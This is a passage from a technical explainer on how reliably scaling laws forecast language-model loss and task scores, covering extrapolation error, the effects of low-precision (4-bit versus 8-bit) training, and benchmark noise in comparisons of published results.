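The forecast at a larger scale u* is ȳ + slope·(u* − ū). Collecting everything that multiplies a single measurement y_j gives its weight in the forecast:

h_j = 1/n + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use this weight to trace errors. An error of ε in run j moves the forecast by h_j·ε. For four runs, each using ten times as much computation as the one before, the weights are as follows.

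| Run | Forecast 10 times beyond the largest run | 100 times beyond | 10,000 times beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Second | 0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Largest | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

An error in a data point at either end of the fitted range tilts the line, and the effect of the tilt grows the further the line is extrapolated, whereas an error near the middle only raises or lowers the line slightly.

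The largest run matters even more than its weight suggests, because little of its loss lies above the floor. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a run with 10^22 operations has a loss of 2.14 nats, of which 0.323 are above the floor. Measuring the total loss 1 percent too high overstates the part above the floor by 6.6 percent. The forecast for that part is then 9 percent too high at 100 times the computation and 13 percent too high at 10,000 times. At those scales, a developer would overestimate the computation needed for a given loss by factors of about 1.6 and 2, respectively.

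At the small end, measured loss is more likely to be too high than too low, because small models are hard to tune. The negative weight turns this error into a forecast that is too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues trained models with many random settings for the learning rate, batch size and similar choices. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. They then fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 settings per size, they found no usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

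### Uncertainty in the exponent and the floor

An error in the exponent κ compounds with every tenfold increase in computation. If κ is wrong by 0.01 and the fitted curve is right at the largest of the small runs, the forecast of the loss above the floor is off by about 5 percent at 100 times that run's computation and 10 percent at 10,000 times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) illustrates this widening with a fixed floor, and adds that estimating the floor introduces further uncertainty, which is tied to the uncertainty in the exponent.

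The fitted exponent depends on the floor because the fit subtracts the floor from every measured loss. A higher floor removes a larger share from the big runs, which have less loss above it, so the fitted line becomes steeper and the exponent rises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns of this distortion.

Fitting a line three times to four exact losses from the refitted Chinchilla curve shows the size of the error. The losses are at 10^19, 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 operations. One fit uses the correct floor, and the other two use floors that are too low and too high by 0.03 nats, the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues reported.

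| | Floor 1.787 | Floor 1.817 | Floor 1.847 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted exponent | 0.169 | 0.178 | 0.188 |
| Predicted loss at 10^24 operations | 1.949 | 1.960 | 1.971 |
| Predicted loss at 10^26 operations | 1.861 | 1.880 | 1.899 |
| Computation needed for a loss of 1.960, relative to the middle curve | 0.68 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Computation needed for a loss of 1.880, relative to the middle curve | 0.27 | 1 | 12 |

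The two altered curves miss the four losses by at most 0.005 nats, an error that could easily go unnoticed in real measurements. Their predictions differ by 0.02 nats at two orders of magnitude beyond the data and by 0.04 nats at four. Because the curve is so flat there, these small differences in loss correspond to estimates of the required computation that differ by factors of 2.5 and 45, respectively.

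The choice of floor can change which of two designs looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal numbers at a steady size. The older placement was predicted to overtake the newer one somewhere beyond the tested sizes when each design had its own floor, but not when they shared one. The same could happen in a comparison of 4-bit and 16-bit training.

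Better optimization does not remove the ambiguity. Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed data that two different laws can fit with errors within 1 percent of the minimum. When extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, the laws differ by a factor of 74.6 in the computation they predict is needed to reach the same loss. To measure this ambiguity, the paper proposes an algorithm that divides the possible constants into boxes, discards boxes that cannot contain a good fit and returns the range of forecasts from the rest. For a law with three constants, computing each end of the range took under a minute. For five constants at tight tolerances, the calculation exceeded the team's computing budget. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of constants, and every hardware-dependent term adds constants.

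### Why an added term can make a forecast worse

Adding a term to a least-squares fit cannot increase the error on the fitted runs, because setting the term's coefficient to zero gives the original fit. The error usually falls a little even if the term only fits noise, but the same term can make the extrapolated forecast less accurate.

Let z be an added variable, such as the logarithm of the block size, let δ be its true effect on y, and suppose that z varied independently of the other variables. A law without z makes an error of δ·(z* − z̄) when it predicts a run at z*. A law with z avoids that error on average, but its estimate of δ is uncertain. With noise σ in each run, the added uncertainty in the forecast is

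σ·|z* − z̄| / √S_z, with S_z = Σ(z_j − z̄)²

The distance z* − z̄ appears in both expressions and cancels. The term therefore improves the forecast only if |δ| is larger than σ/√S_z, the standard error of its coefficient. If z barely varied, S_z is close to zero, and even a real effect may be too small to justify including the term.

Suppose a team measures the precision penalty in two runs, each with an uncertainty of 5 percent, and fits a power of D to the results. If the runs used 10 and 100 billion tokens, the typical error at 10 trillion tokens is about 20 percent. If they used 10 and 20 billion, the error is about a factor of two. The block-size term in the Tencent law has a similar weakness, because its smallest models had different block sizes only in a 3-bit format.

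Kim and colleagues tested several versions of their law on larger models and longer runs than those used to fit it. Removing the term for permanent error in the forward pass tripled the mean squared error of the predictions, while removing the corresponding term for the backward pass raised it by only 9 percent. Giving the formula more freedom, by letting the effective amount of text also depend on forward rounding, made the predictions about 5 percent worse.

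Even the basic law may have more constants than the data can determine. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted more than a thousand laws to results they collected for 485 language models. Three combinations of the five constants accounted for 99.49 percent of the constants' variation across these laws, because A varies closely with α, and B with β. Extra constants still help when the runs vary enough to measure them, as the coupled law's much lower error on Meta's held-out runs showed.

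### Choosing runs that extrapolate well

The formula for S implies that widening the range of scales reduces the error in the slope more than adding runs does. For n runs spread evenly over a logarithmic range R, S is roughly nR²/12, so the error falls as 1/(R√n). Doubling the range therefore reduces the error as much as quadrupling the number of runs. Lourie and colleagues likewise prefer a few well-separated sizes to many similar ones.

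They also recommend concentrating tuning where it affects the forecast most. With M random trials at one scale, the gap between the best result and the true optimum shrinks as M^(−2/g), where g is the effective number of settings that matter. By their calculation, a search that needs 100 trials when g = 2 needs about 14 when g = 1 and about 860 when g = 3. In their experiments, g fell towards 1 as models grew. The smallest models therefore need the longest searches, which is practical because one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

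Choshen and colleagues are more cautious about extrapolation. Their best error was typically 4 percent, and repeated runs of the same model can differ by up to 3.5 percent. They predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1 percent from 1-billion-parameter models, using a size term from another model family. For the 175-billion-parameter OPT model, the same approach was off by 37 percent when the largest model in the fit had 8.7 billion parameters, 25 percent when it had 13 billion and 15 percent when it had 30 billion. An error of 4 percent is more than twice the 1.5 percent gap in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, so only paired runs can measure the precision penalty.

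For a new model family, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* recommends training at least five models, even if they are small, and fitting the law to measurements from throughout each run, except about the first 10 billion tokens. Using measurements from throughout a run is risky for low-precision training, because the penalty from low precision can widen as the learning rate falls near the end. Lourie and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate before measuring cut the error on larger models by 98 percent.

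A forecast also needs a realistic range. Researchers often report the spread of bootstrapped predictions, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this covers uncertainty in the fitted curve and omits the scatter of new runs around it. The paper instead fits the law to the smaller runs, predicts the larger ones and sets the range from the distribution of the errors. This method assumes that errors in the forecast will resemble those in the test, so a test that extrapolates 10 times beyond the fitted runs gives too narrow a range for a forecast that extrapolates 100 times beyond them.

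### Three kinds of hardware-dependent term

A hardware-dependent term in a scaling law can describe a constant multiplier on computation, a change in how fast loss falls, or a breakdown in training. Kumar's training law describes a constant multiplier on computation.

None of the laws Kim and colleagues compare changes α or β directly, but the slope of the curve can still change, as it does in Chen's law. At 20 tokens per parameter and with blocks of 16, Chen's constants imply that a 4-bit run wastes a factor of 1.34 in computation at 10^22 operations and 1.52 at 10^24.

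Breakdown includes a loss that starts to rise, as in the Tencent law, and a run that diverges. *Stable FP4 Training via Transposition-Invariant Block Quantization* (2026) names two causes of instability in 4-bit training: values too large for the format and rounding errors biased in one direction. Kim's permanent error is between a changed slope and a breakdown, because the loss keeps falling but never reaches the high-precision floor.

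The table compares these effects for a 4-bit run whose penalty is 0.020 nats at 10^22 operations, the largest scale in the fit. The high-precision curve is again the refitted Chinchilla curve. The compute factor is how many times fewer operations a high-precision run would need to reach the same loss, and the lag assumes training computation grows fourfold a year. The growing penalty rises at the rate the Tencent law implies for 20 tokens per parameter.

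| Effect | Penalty at 10^21 | Penalty at 10^22 | Penalty at 10^24 | Compute factor at 10^24 | Lag at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant factor | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 1.4 | 3 months |
| Exponent of 0.168 instead of 0.178 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 1.8 | 5 months |
| Permanent error | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 2.1 | 6 months |
| Growing penalty | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 3.8 | 12 months |

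A constant factor delays a forecast by the same three months however far it extrapolates. The other delays grow with distance, but none is large at 100 times the largest fitted run. At 10,000 times, the compute factor is 2.4 for the changed exponent, 4.7 for the permanent error and 75 for the growing penalty. In this example, the loss with a growing penalty starts to rise only at about 14,000 times the largest fitted run, so the reversal would not appear even in a forecast that extrapolates 100 times. The table omits runs that diverge, which a forecast can include only as a probability of failure.

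Some of these effects are easier to identify in small experiments than others. At 10^21 operations, a constant factor is easy to distinguish because its penalty is 0.010 nats larger than that of a permanent error. The permanent error and the changed exponent are harder to tell apart at that scale, because their penalties differ by only 0.002 nats, about as much as repeated runs differ.

Theory suggests that rounding may have several effects at once. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analysed a simple model that learns a linear relation from rounded numbers. Rounding reduced the effective amount of data and added an error that remained at any scale. It also reduced the model's effective size when the rounding error did not depend on the size of the number, as with integers, but not when the error grew in proportion to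 the number, as in floating point. The 4-bit format E2M1 fits neither case because its values are partly evenly spaced. The result supports adding a permanent error term to the law but does not show how large that term is in a transformer.

### What a 1.5 percent gap costs

The compute factor in the table comes from a short calculation. Let r be the precision penalty as a share of the high-precision run's loss above the floor. The low-precision run then has a loss above the floor of (1 + r)·K·C^(−κ). A high-precision run reaches the same loss with C/m operations, where (C/m)^(−κ) = (1 + r)·C^(−κ), and therefore

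m = (1 + r)^(1/κ)

For NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, a loss gap of 1.5 percent looks negligible but corresponds to roughly half the computation. The refitted Chinchilla constants give a loss of 2.004 nats, which is 0.187 above the floor. The gap is 0.030 nats, so r is 0.030/0.187, or 0.16, and m is 1.16^(1/0.178), or 2.3. The original Chinchilla constants and Chen's both give an m of 2.1, and the Tencent constants give 1.9.

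The formula assumes that the developer increases model size and training text together. This model had already been trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter, and according to the refitted constants, closing the gap with text alone would take about a hundred times as much. But these constants come from other models and other text, and may understate how much extra text helps. NVIDIA's MXFP4 model needed only 1.36 times as much text to match NVFP4, whereas the refitted constants predict more than twice as much.

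The gap was measured against 8-bit training, so the relevant gain is the speed of 4-bit over 8-bit arithmetic. By NVIDIA's figures, 4-bit arithmetic is 2 times as fast on the GB200 chip and 3 times as fast on the GB300. A penalty factor of about 2 cancels the gain on the GB200 and leaves a factor of about 1.5 on the GB300. The gain is smaller over a whole training run. If multiplication again takes up two thirds of a 16-bit run, 4-bit training is 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as 8-bit training, so the 8-bit run reaches a given loss sooner. Switching the forward pass to 16 bits near the end of training, which cut NVIDIA's gap to 0.5 percent, lowers m to about 1.3 and makes the two formats roughly equal.

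Under Kim's law, 8 bits is also better for large budgets. If NVFP4 runs 3 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic and MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast, 8 bits becomes the better choice for the forward pass at about 10^20 operations and for both passes at about 5 × 10^22. The backward pass can stay in 4 bits up to a larger budget because it accounts for two thirds of the operations and, in the fitted law, causes only about half as much permanent error as the forward pass. These thresholds are only as reliable as the team's estimates of the permanent errors.

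### Does hardware only change the price of computation?

Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that hardware details do not belong in the law at all. In Lu's reading, C stands for "logical compute", the work that a dense model would require at one uniform precision. A separate quantity, efficiency, measures how much logical compute a developer gets per unit of energy:

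energy used = logical compute / efficiency

Lower precision, better software and sparse models raise the efficiency, so they make each step along the curve cheaper and leave the curve as it was. Lu offers this as the reason why one simple law has remained useful through so many changes in hardware and model design. It also explains how progress continues despite diminishing returns. If efficiency doubles b times a year and the yearly energy budget stays constant, the logical compute accumulated after t years grows by the factor

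1 + (2^(bt) − 1)/(b·ln 2)

If efficiency doubles every two years, this factor is about 90 after ten years, compared with 11 if efficiency never improves. With the doublings, Lu's illustrative value of κ = 0.063 leaves 75 percent of the original loss above the floor after ten years. The refitted Chinchilla exponent would leave 45 percent. Separating price from the scaling law therefore doesn't remove the uncertainty in the exponent.

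A constant factor fits Lu's account exactly, because it changes only the efficiency. A forecaster can measure the factor once and use it at every scale.

A changed exponent is harder to fit into the account, because f then depends on how much computation the developer uses. If f falls as C^(−η), the loss above the floor falls as C^(−κ(1 − η)). When the exponent drops from 0.178 to 0.168, as in the table, η is 0.056, and each unit of logical compute takes 30 percent more computation with every hundredfold increase in scale. Lu could still call this a change in efficiency, but an efficiency measured in small runs would no longer apply to large ones. The best precision would also depend on the compute budget, as it does in Kim's law.

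Lu's claim does not fit cases of breakdown. If low precision adds a permanent error, 4-bit training cannot reach some losses that a high-precision run can, however much compute it uses. A run that diverges uses energy but yields no useful logical compute. Lu's wording partly avoids this problem by referring to optimizations that succeed in preserving the reference model's loss. That makes the claim close to true by definition, and it leaves open which optimizations will succeed at an untried scale.

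On this argument, these terms can delay a forecast by only a limited amount. A developer who finds that 4-bit training no longer works well enough can return to 8 bits and lose only the speed advantage, a factor of 2 to 3. With computation growing fourfold a year, that is a delay of 6 to 10 months. The limit holds only if the developer notices the problem early, since a run that fails after trillions of tokens also wastes the computation already used.

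## From predicted loss to performance on tasks

The delays in the previous section are all delays in reaching a given loss. Predicting task scores from loss is less reliable than predicting loss from computation, and a number format could in principle affect scores in ways that are not reflected in the loss.

### OpenAI's advance prediction for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts of GPT-4's loss and scores. Shortly after the main training run began, the company predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training text. It did this by fitting a power law with a lower limit on loss to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The prediction was highly accurate.

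To predict a score, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, the company fitted

−mean(log pass rate) = a·C^(−k)

where a and k are constants. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for most of the others were almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

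The logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. It therefore predicted how an existing ability would improve, which is easier than predicting when a new one will appear.

OpenAI gives Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task that remained hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was a sensible decision when its outcome suggests the opposite. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so an extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's hardware or training computation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number format mattered.

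### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

OpenAI had a good reason to use the logarithm of the pass rate. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the probability that a model gives a particular answer is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its total loss on that answer. If the answer has ten tokens, ℓ is ten times the average loss per token. The table shows the effect of repeatedly halving that average. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent and no floor on the loss, each row takes about 49 times as much computation as the row above.

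| Loss per token (nats) | Typical probability of one correct token | Probability that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test with 100 such questions, the first two models would get about zero and two answers right, and the ability would then seem to appear suddenly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, proposed this in 2023 as an explanation for "emergent" abilities, which are absent in small models and present in larger ones. In their addition example, as described by Quanta Magazine, the models improved gradually as they grew when partly correct sums received credit.

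If this explanation is right, a forecaster can extrapolate the loss on correct answers, which changes smoothly, and then convert it to a score. The conversion is harder for multiple-choice questions. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models assign to the wrong options. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the right option from 10 to 20 percent, but also raise that of a wrong option from 8 to 25 percent. Its loss on the right answer would fall, but it would now get the question wrong.

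Scoring rules do not explain every jump in performance. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them throughout training on 12 tasks. Scores on eight tasks improved steadily from the start. The other four tasks were MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each. On these, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

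The team then rescored the two exam-style tests with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, improved before the threshold, but to no better than 0.75. A model that gives every option 25 percent gets the same score (0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75), so the early improvement did not show that the models knew any answers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the general point that a smooth curve means little without a comparison to the task's baseline.

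A threshold like this is a serious problem for a forecast. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored near chance on those four tasks, so nobody could have fitted a useful curve to their scores. The threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other developers' models, because the loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

### How often scores follow a simple curve

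The hard cases might be rare exceptions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked this with published results for 46 tasks. The simplest relation in use is

score = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is the loss on held-out text and a, b and c are constants. On a suitably transformed axis, this curve is a straight line. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, followed such a line closely.

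The three researchers sorted the other 28 tasks by the shape of their plots. On some tasks the models got worse as their loss fell, and on others the scores went up and down. In a third group, scores improved but were so scattered that the curve was hard to use, and a fourth group showed no trend. In the last group, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply, in an S-shape. The paper gives no numerical cut-off between the categories, so another team might sort the borderline cases differently.

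Some of the failures may come from the choice of models. Lourie and colleagues compared two groups' results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. One group's models had losses too similar to show a trend. The other group's results covered a wider range and showed a clearer trend. The 39 percent figure therefore describes one collection of tasks and models, and it could be higher for larger models.

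Small changes of set-up also altered the results:

- On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed better than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on C4 text. When they measured it on computer code, the order reversed.
- On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with one group's models and test software but followed a clean curve with another's. The two versions of the test even had different numbers of answer choices.

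A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by keeping the test software and the validation text fixed, but this does not help with tasks whose scores really fall and rise again.

### Forecasts for answers that the model writes itself

None of those 46 tasks required the model to write out a solution, which is what users mostly want from it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied such tasks with Pythia, a family of eight public models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They took 128 problems each from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems, and let every model try each problem many times. Their score is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and they fitted

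−log(score) = E₀ + C₀·C^(−α)

with separate constants for each k. To test the law, they pretended that the most expensive model did not exist and predicted its GSM8K score from cheaper ones. The forecast was useful only if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's computation, or about 1.5 for 10,000 attempts. If training computation grows fourfold a year, a factor of 100 takes about 3.3 years.

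Even within that range, the error for up to 100 attempts levelled off at about 10 percent of −log(score). An error of that size would put the forecast between 47 and 54 percent for a true score of 50 percent, and between 1.4 and 3 percent for a true score of 2 percent.

The fitted floor E₀ is a reason not to extrapolate much further. At the smallest number of attempts it is about 2, which caps the predicted score at e^(−2), or 14 percent, for any amount of computation. A second law with separate terms for parameters and tokens gives a floor of 3.87 and a cap of 2 percent. GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K, after training that included some of the set's practice problems. The caps therefore describe Pythia and its training text, and are weak evidence of how well language models in general can do mathematics.

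The second law fitted the data more closely than the first but predicted the largest model no better, as with the added terms in the previous section. A third law used the probability that each model assigned to a correct written solution. Its constants barely changed when the fit used only models with up to 100,000 times less computation than the target. This suggests that the relationship between answer probability and score is more stable than the one between computation and score. But a forecaster using the third law first has to predict the answer probability for a model that does not exist yet, and the law's overall accuracy in the tests was similar to that of the other two.

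OpenAI's forecast extrapolated further, by a factor of 1,000. It covered only problems that the small models could sometimes solve, and the company had designed its training methods to behave predictably across scales.

### Equal loss and equal ability

A developer who cannot predict a model's score may still be able to predict that two models will score the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues assume that models trained on the same data have the same abilities if their losses are equal. They tested this assumption with two transformer designs on several tasks, including easy science questions, and the results for both designs fell on one curve. If this also held across number formats, a hardware-dependent term would only need to predict the loss correctly.

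The assumption comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. Using more than 6,000 saved states of models in training, they related the loss on ordinary text to the loss on the correct answers of test questions:

L_task − E_task = K·(L_text − E_text)^κ

Each E is a floor, and K and κ are fitted constants. The team then changed one part of the set-up at a time to see whether the curve moved. Changing the training text moved it substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture made little difference, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings made almost none.

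But the agreement between models is only approximate. The team trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters, on about 8 billion tokens of educational web text. Both reached a loss of 2.90 on held-out text from that collection. On the test questions, the transformer's average loss was 4.04 and the Mamba model's was 3.88, and on easy science questions they differed by 0.46 nats. Training on C4 instead raised both averages to almost 4.8. Models with equal loss on the same training text therefore perform much more alike than models trained on different text, but they still differ by more than the precision penalties of 0.02 or 0.03 nats in earlier sections.

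The result also requires that the models share their training data and are compared on the same validation text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied conventional training methods, without further training for particular tasks. They measured loss only on correct answers, although multiple-choice accuracy also depends on the wrong options. They did not vary number format.

Two other studies found the same pattern in actual scores. Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with equal loss scored about the same on all 12 tasks when they shared the same training text, tokenizer and architecture. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a single curve relating loss to scores across several model sizes and several ways of getting more from a limited supply of text.

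### Exceptions to the rule

The condition about data is easy to violate. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture on different mixtures of the same sources. The two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning with equal computation. Developers also change the mixture during a run. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a second training stage in which lower final losses came with worse task scores, probably because the training text no longer resembled the tasks.

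Other exceptions occur even when the training data stay the same. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Chen whose team fitted a precision law) changed the optimizer of a 3-billion-parameter model and improved its accuracy on GSM8K by up to 15 percent, while its pretraining loss stayed almost the same. They explain that pretraining loss is an average over many sources of text, so two models can have the same average while one is closer to the best settings for each source. That model should perform better on a new task. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had tested only common optimizer settings and had acknowledged that such an exception was possible.

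The relation between loss and task performance can also depend on a model's shape. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared a model with 64 wide layers and one with 256 narrow layers, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The 64-layer model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on the tasks.

Given these exceptions, rounding could plausibly break the link between loss and task scores too. It changes the path of training, as an optimizer does, and it may raise the loss on some tokens more than others. Ge and colleagues predicted scores better when they weighted each token's loss separately. A number format that mainly affected unimportant tokens would raise the average loss but leave the scores almost unchanged.

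### Scores after 4-bit and 8-bit training

NVIDIA ran the same tests on the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of its 12-billion-parameter model, which allows a direct check. The table shows nine of the 14 individual results in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*.

| Test | 8-bit training | 4-bit training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.36 | 76.57 | −0.79 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 | −0.04 |
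| AGIEval (exams, in English) | 67.01 | 70.31 | +3.30 |
| GSM8K | 89.08 | 92.27 | +3.19 |
| MATH | 83.32 | 81.48 | −1.84 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 81.87 | 85.53 | +3.66 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 59.93 | 57.43 | −2.50 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 59.11 | 55.91 | −3.20 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 80.58 | 78.77 | −1.81 |

The average of the two programming scores fell from 59.52 to 56.67, the largest drop in any of NVIDIA's categories. Over all 14 tests, the 4-bit model did better on five, worse on eight, and tied on one. Both models averaged 74.3 percent.

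NVIDIA's engineers suspect that noise explains the programming result, partly because the MBPP+ score dropped at the last measurement. A rough calculation supports this. If two models disagree on a fraction q of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(q/n). HumanEval+ has 164 problems and MBPP+ has 378. If the models disagree on a fifth of the problems, the standard errors are 3.5 and 2.3 points, and 2.1 points for the average of the two tests. The drop of 2.85 points is only 1.4 times the standard error of that average. For MMLU-Pro, with about 12,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points, so the near-tie on that test is much better evidence than the programming result.

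The choice of questions is not the only source of noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, and the two models can disagree on at most 19 percent of them, so the standard error of the difference in their scores is at most 1.2 points. The 4-bit model's gain of 3.2 points is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. Rounding seems unlikely to improve arithmetic, especially as the MATH score fell. More probably, any two training runs of this kind would differ by a few points on some tests. Across all 14 tests, the differences have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, which is a reasonable estimate of the noise in a single comparison. The average difference is then uncertain by about 0.6 points, or somewhat more because several tests overlap.

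The formula from *LLMs on the Line* shows what to expect if precision affects scores only through the loss. The previous section put the 4-bit model's loss above the floor 16 percent higher than its twin's. With κ = 1, its loss on correct answers, above their own floor, would also be 16 percent higher. If those answers had no floor, an average score of 74.3 percent would fall to about 70.9 percent. If the floor made up nine tenths of the loss, as it does for ordinary text, the score would fall by only about 0.3 points. (This treats every score as the probability of an exact answer, which is crude for multiple-choice tests.)

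NVIDIA's results are evidence against the larger drop but cannot detect the smaller one. They therefore cannot confirm that equal loss means equal ability across number formats, though they give no sign that 4-bit training harms task performance more than its effect on loss would suggest. The engineers ran both finished models in 16 bits for these tests, which removed the forward-pass rounding that had caused most of the loss gap in their switching experiment. A model that runs in 4 bits might therefore score lower.

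Small differences in loss often don't show up in task scores, for reasons unrelated to precision. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two optimizers on a model with 130 million parameters. Their losses differed by 0.017 nats, about the size of a precision penalty, but they averaged 41.7 and 42.0 percent accuracy on seven tasks. Models this small score near chance on several of those tasks. To estimate the effect of precision on scores, a developer would need repeated runs in both formats, which are expensive at 10 trillion tokens.

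### Rounding after training affects some tasks more

Developers can study quantization after training much more cheaply, because they can round one model in hundreds of ways. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, tested 293 configurations of the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, in which only the weights were rounded. They divided 14 tests into memorization of facts, application of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted a law to each group:

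−ln(accuracy) = A·N^α·(log₂P)^β·(log₂S)^γ·G^δ

Accuracy here runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect score. P is the number of bits, G is the block size and S is the number of sample texts that the rounding method uses to limit its errors. The table gives the exponents for Qwen3 and shows their effect on a model with 80 percent accuracy before each change.

| Type of task | β (bits) | δ (block size) | Accuracy after a change from 8 to 4 bits | Accuracy after a change from blocks of 32 to 128 |
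|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | −0.964 | 0.064 | 72% | 78.4% |
| Application | −0.982 | 0.069 | 72% | 78.2% |
| Reasoning | −1.356 | 0.087 | 68% | 77.7% |

Reasoning suffers most from fewer bits. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because rounding errors build up over a long chain of steps. On Llama-3 the order is similar but the gap is small, with β at −1.65 for reasoning and −1.60 for memorization.

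The ranking is more reliable than the size of the drops. The overall law, with β = −1.067, implies that going from 8 to 16 bits would raise accuracy from 80 to 85 percent, but the team measured almost identical results at the two precisions. A power of log₂P cannot level off that quickly, so the law probably also overestimates the drop in accuracy from 8 to 4 bits.

At 2 bits, models with fewer than 2 billion parameters failed on all the tasks. In models with at least 4 billion, small blocks and enough sample texts preserved much of the memorization and application, but reasoning collapsed regardless of the settings. The main fit excludes the 2-bit results and any configuration that scored close to chance, so, like a fit that leaves out diverged training runs, it describes only the cases in which the method worked.

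These results differ from those of NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, which scored higher on one mathematics test and lower on another after 4-bit training. However, that model had adapted to rounding during training. Forecasters therefore need to estimate the effect of precision during training separately from its effect when the model is used, and the latter may depend on the task.

Most models also go through further training before release, which can change how they rank against each other. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. One version had a pretraining loss of 2.706, almost 4 percent above the lowest loss of 2.609, yet it did noticeably better than the lowest-loss version after fine-tuning on particular tasks. That gap in loss is more than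 twice the gap between NVIDIA's 4-bit and 8-bit models.

There is little evidence on how 4-bit arithmetic affects post-training. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a model post-trained in NVFP4, which generated its practice answers in 8 bits, came within 2 percent of a 16-bit version's performance. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* leaves post-training to future work.

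## What data on released models show about compute and capability

Few forecasters can afford to train a model twice to see the effect of one change, so most relate the test scores of released models to estimates of their training compute. These observational studies cover a wider range of compute than any controlled experiment, and the scores often include the effects of post-training. But released models differ in algorithms, training text, number format and testing conditions, which makes the effect of compute hard to isolate.

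### Putting many tests on one scale

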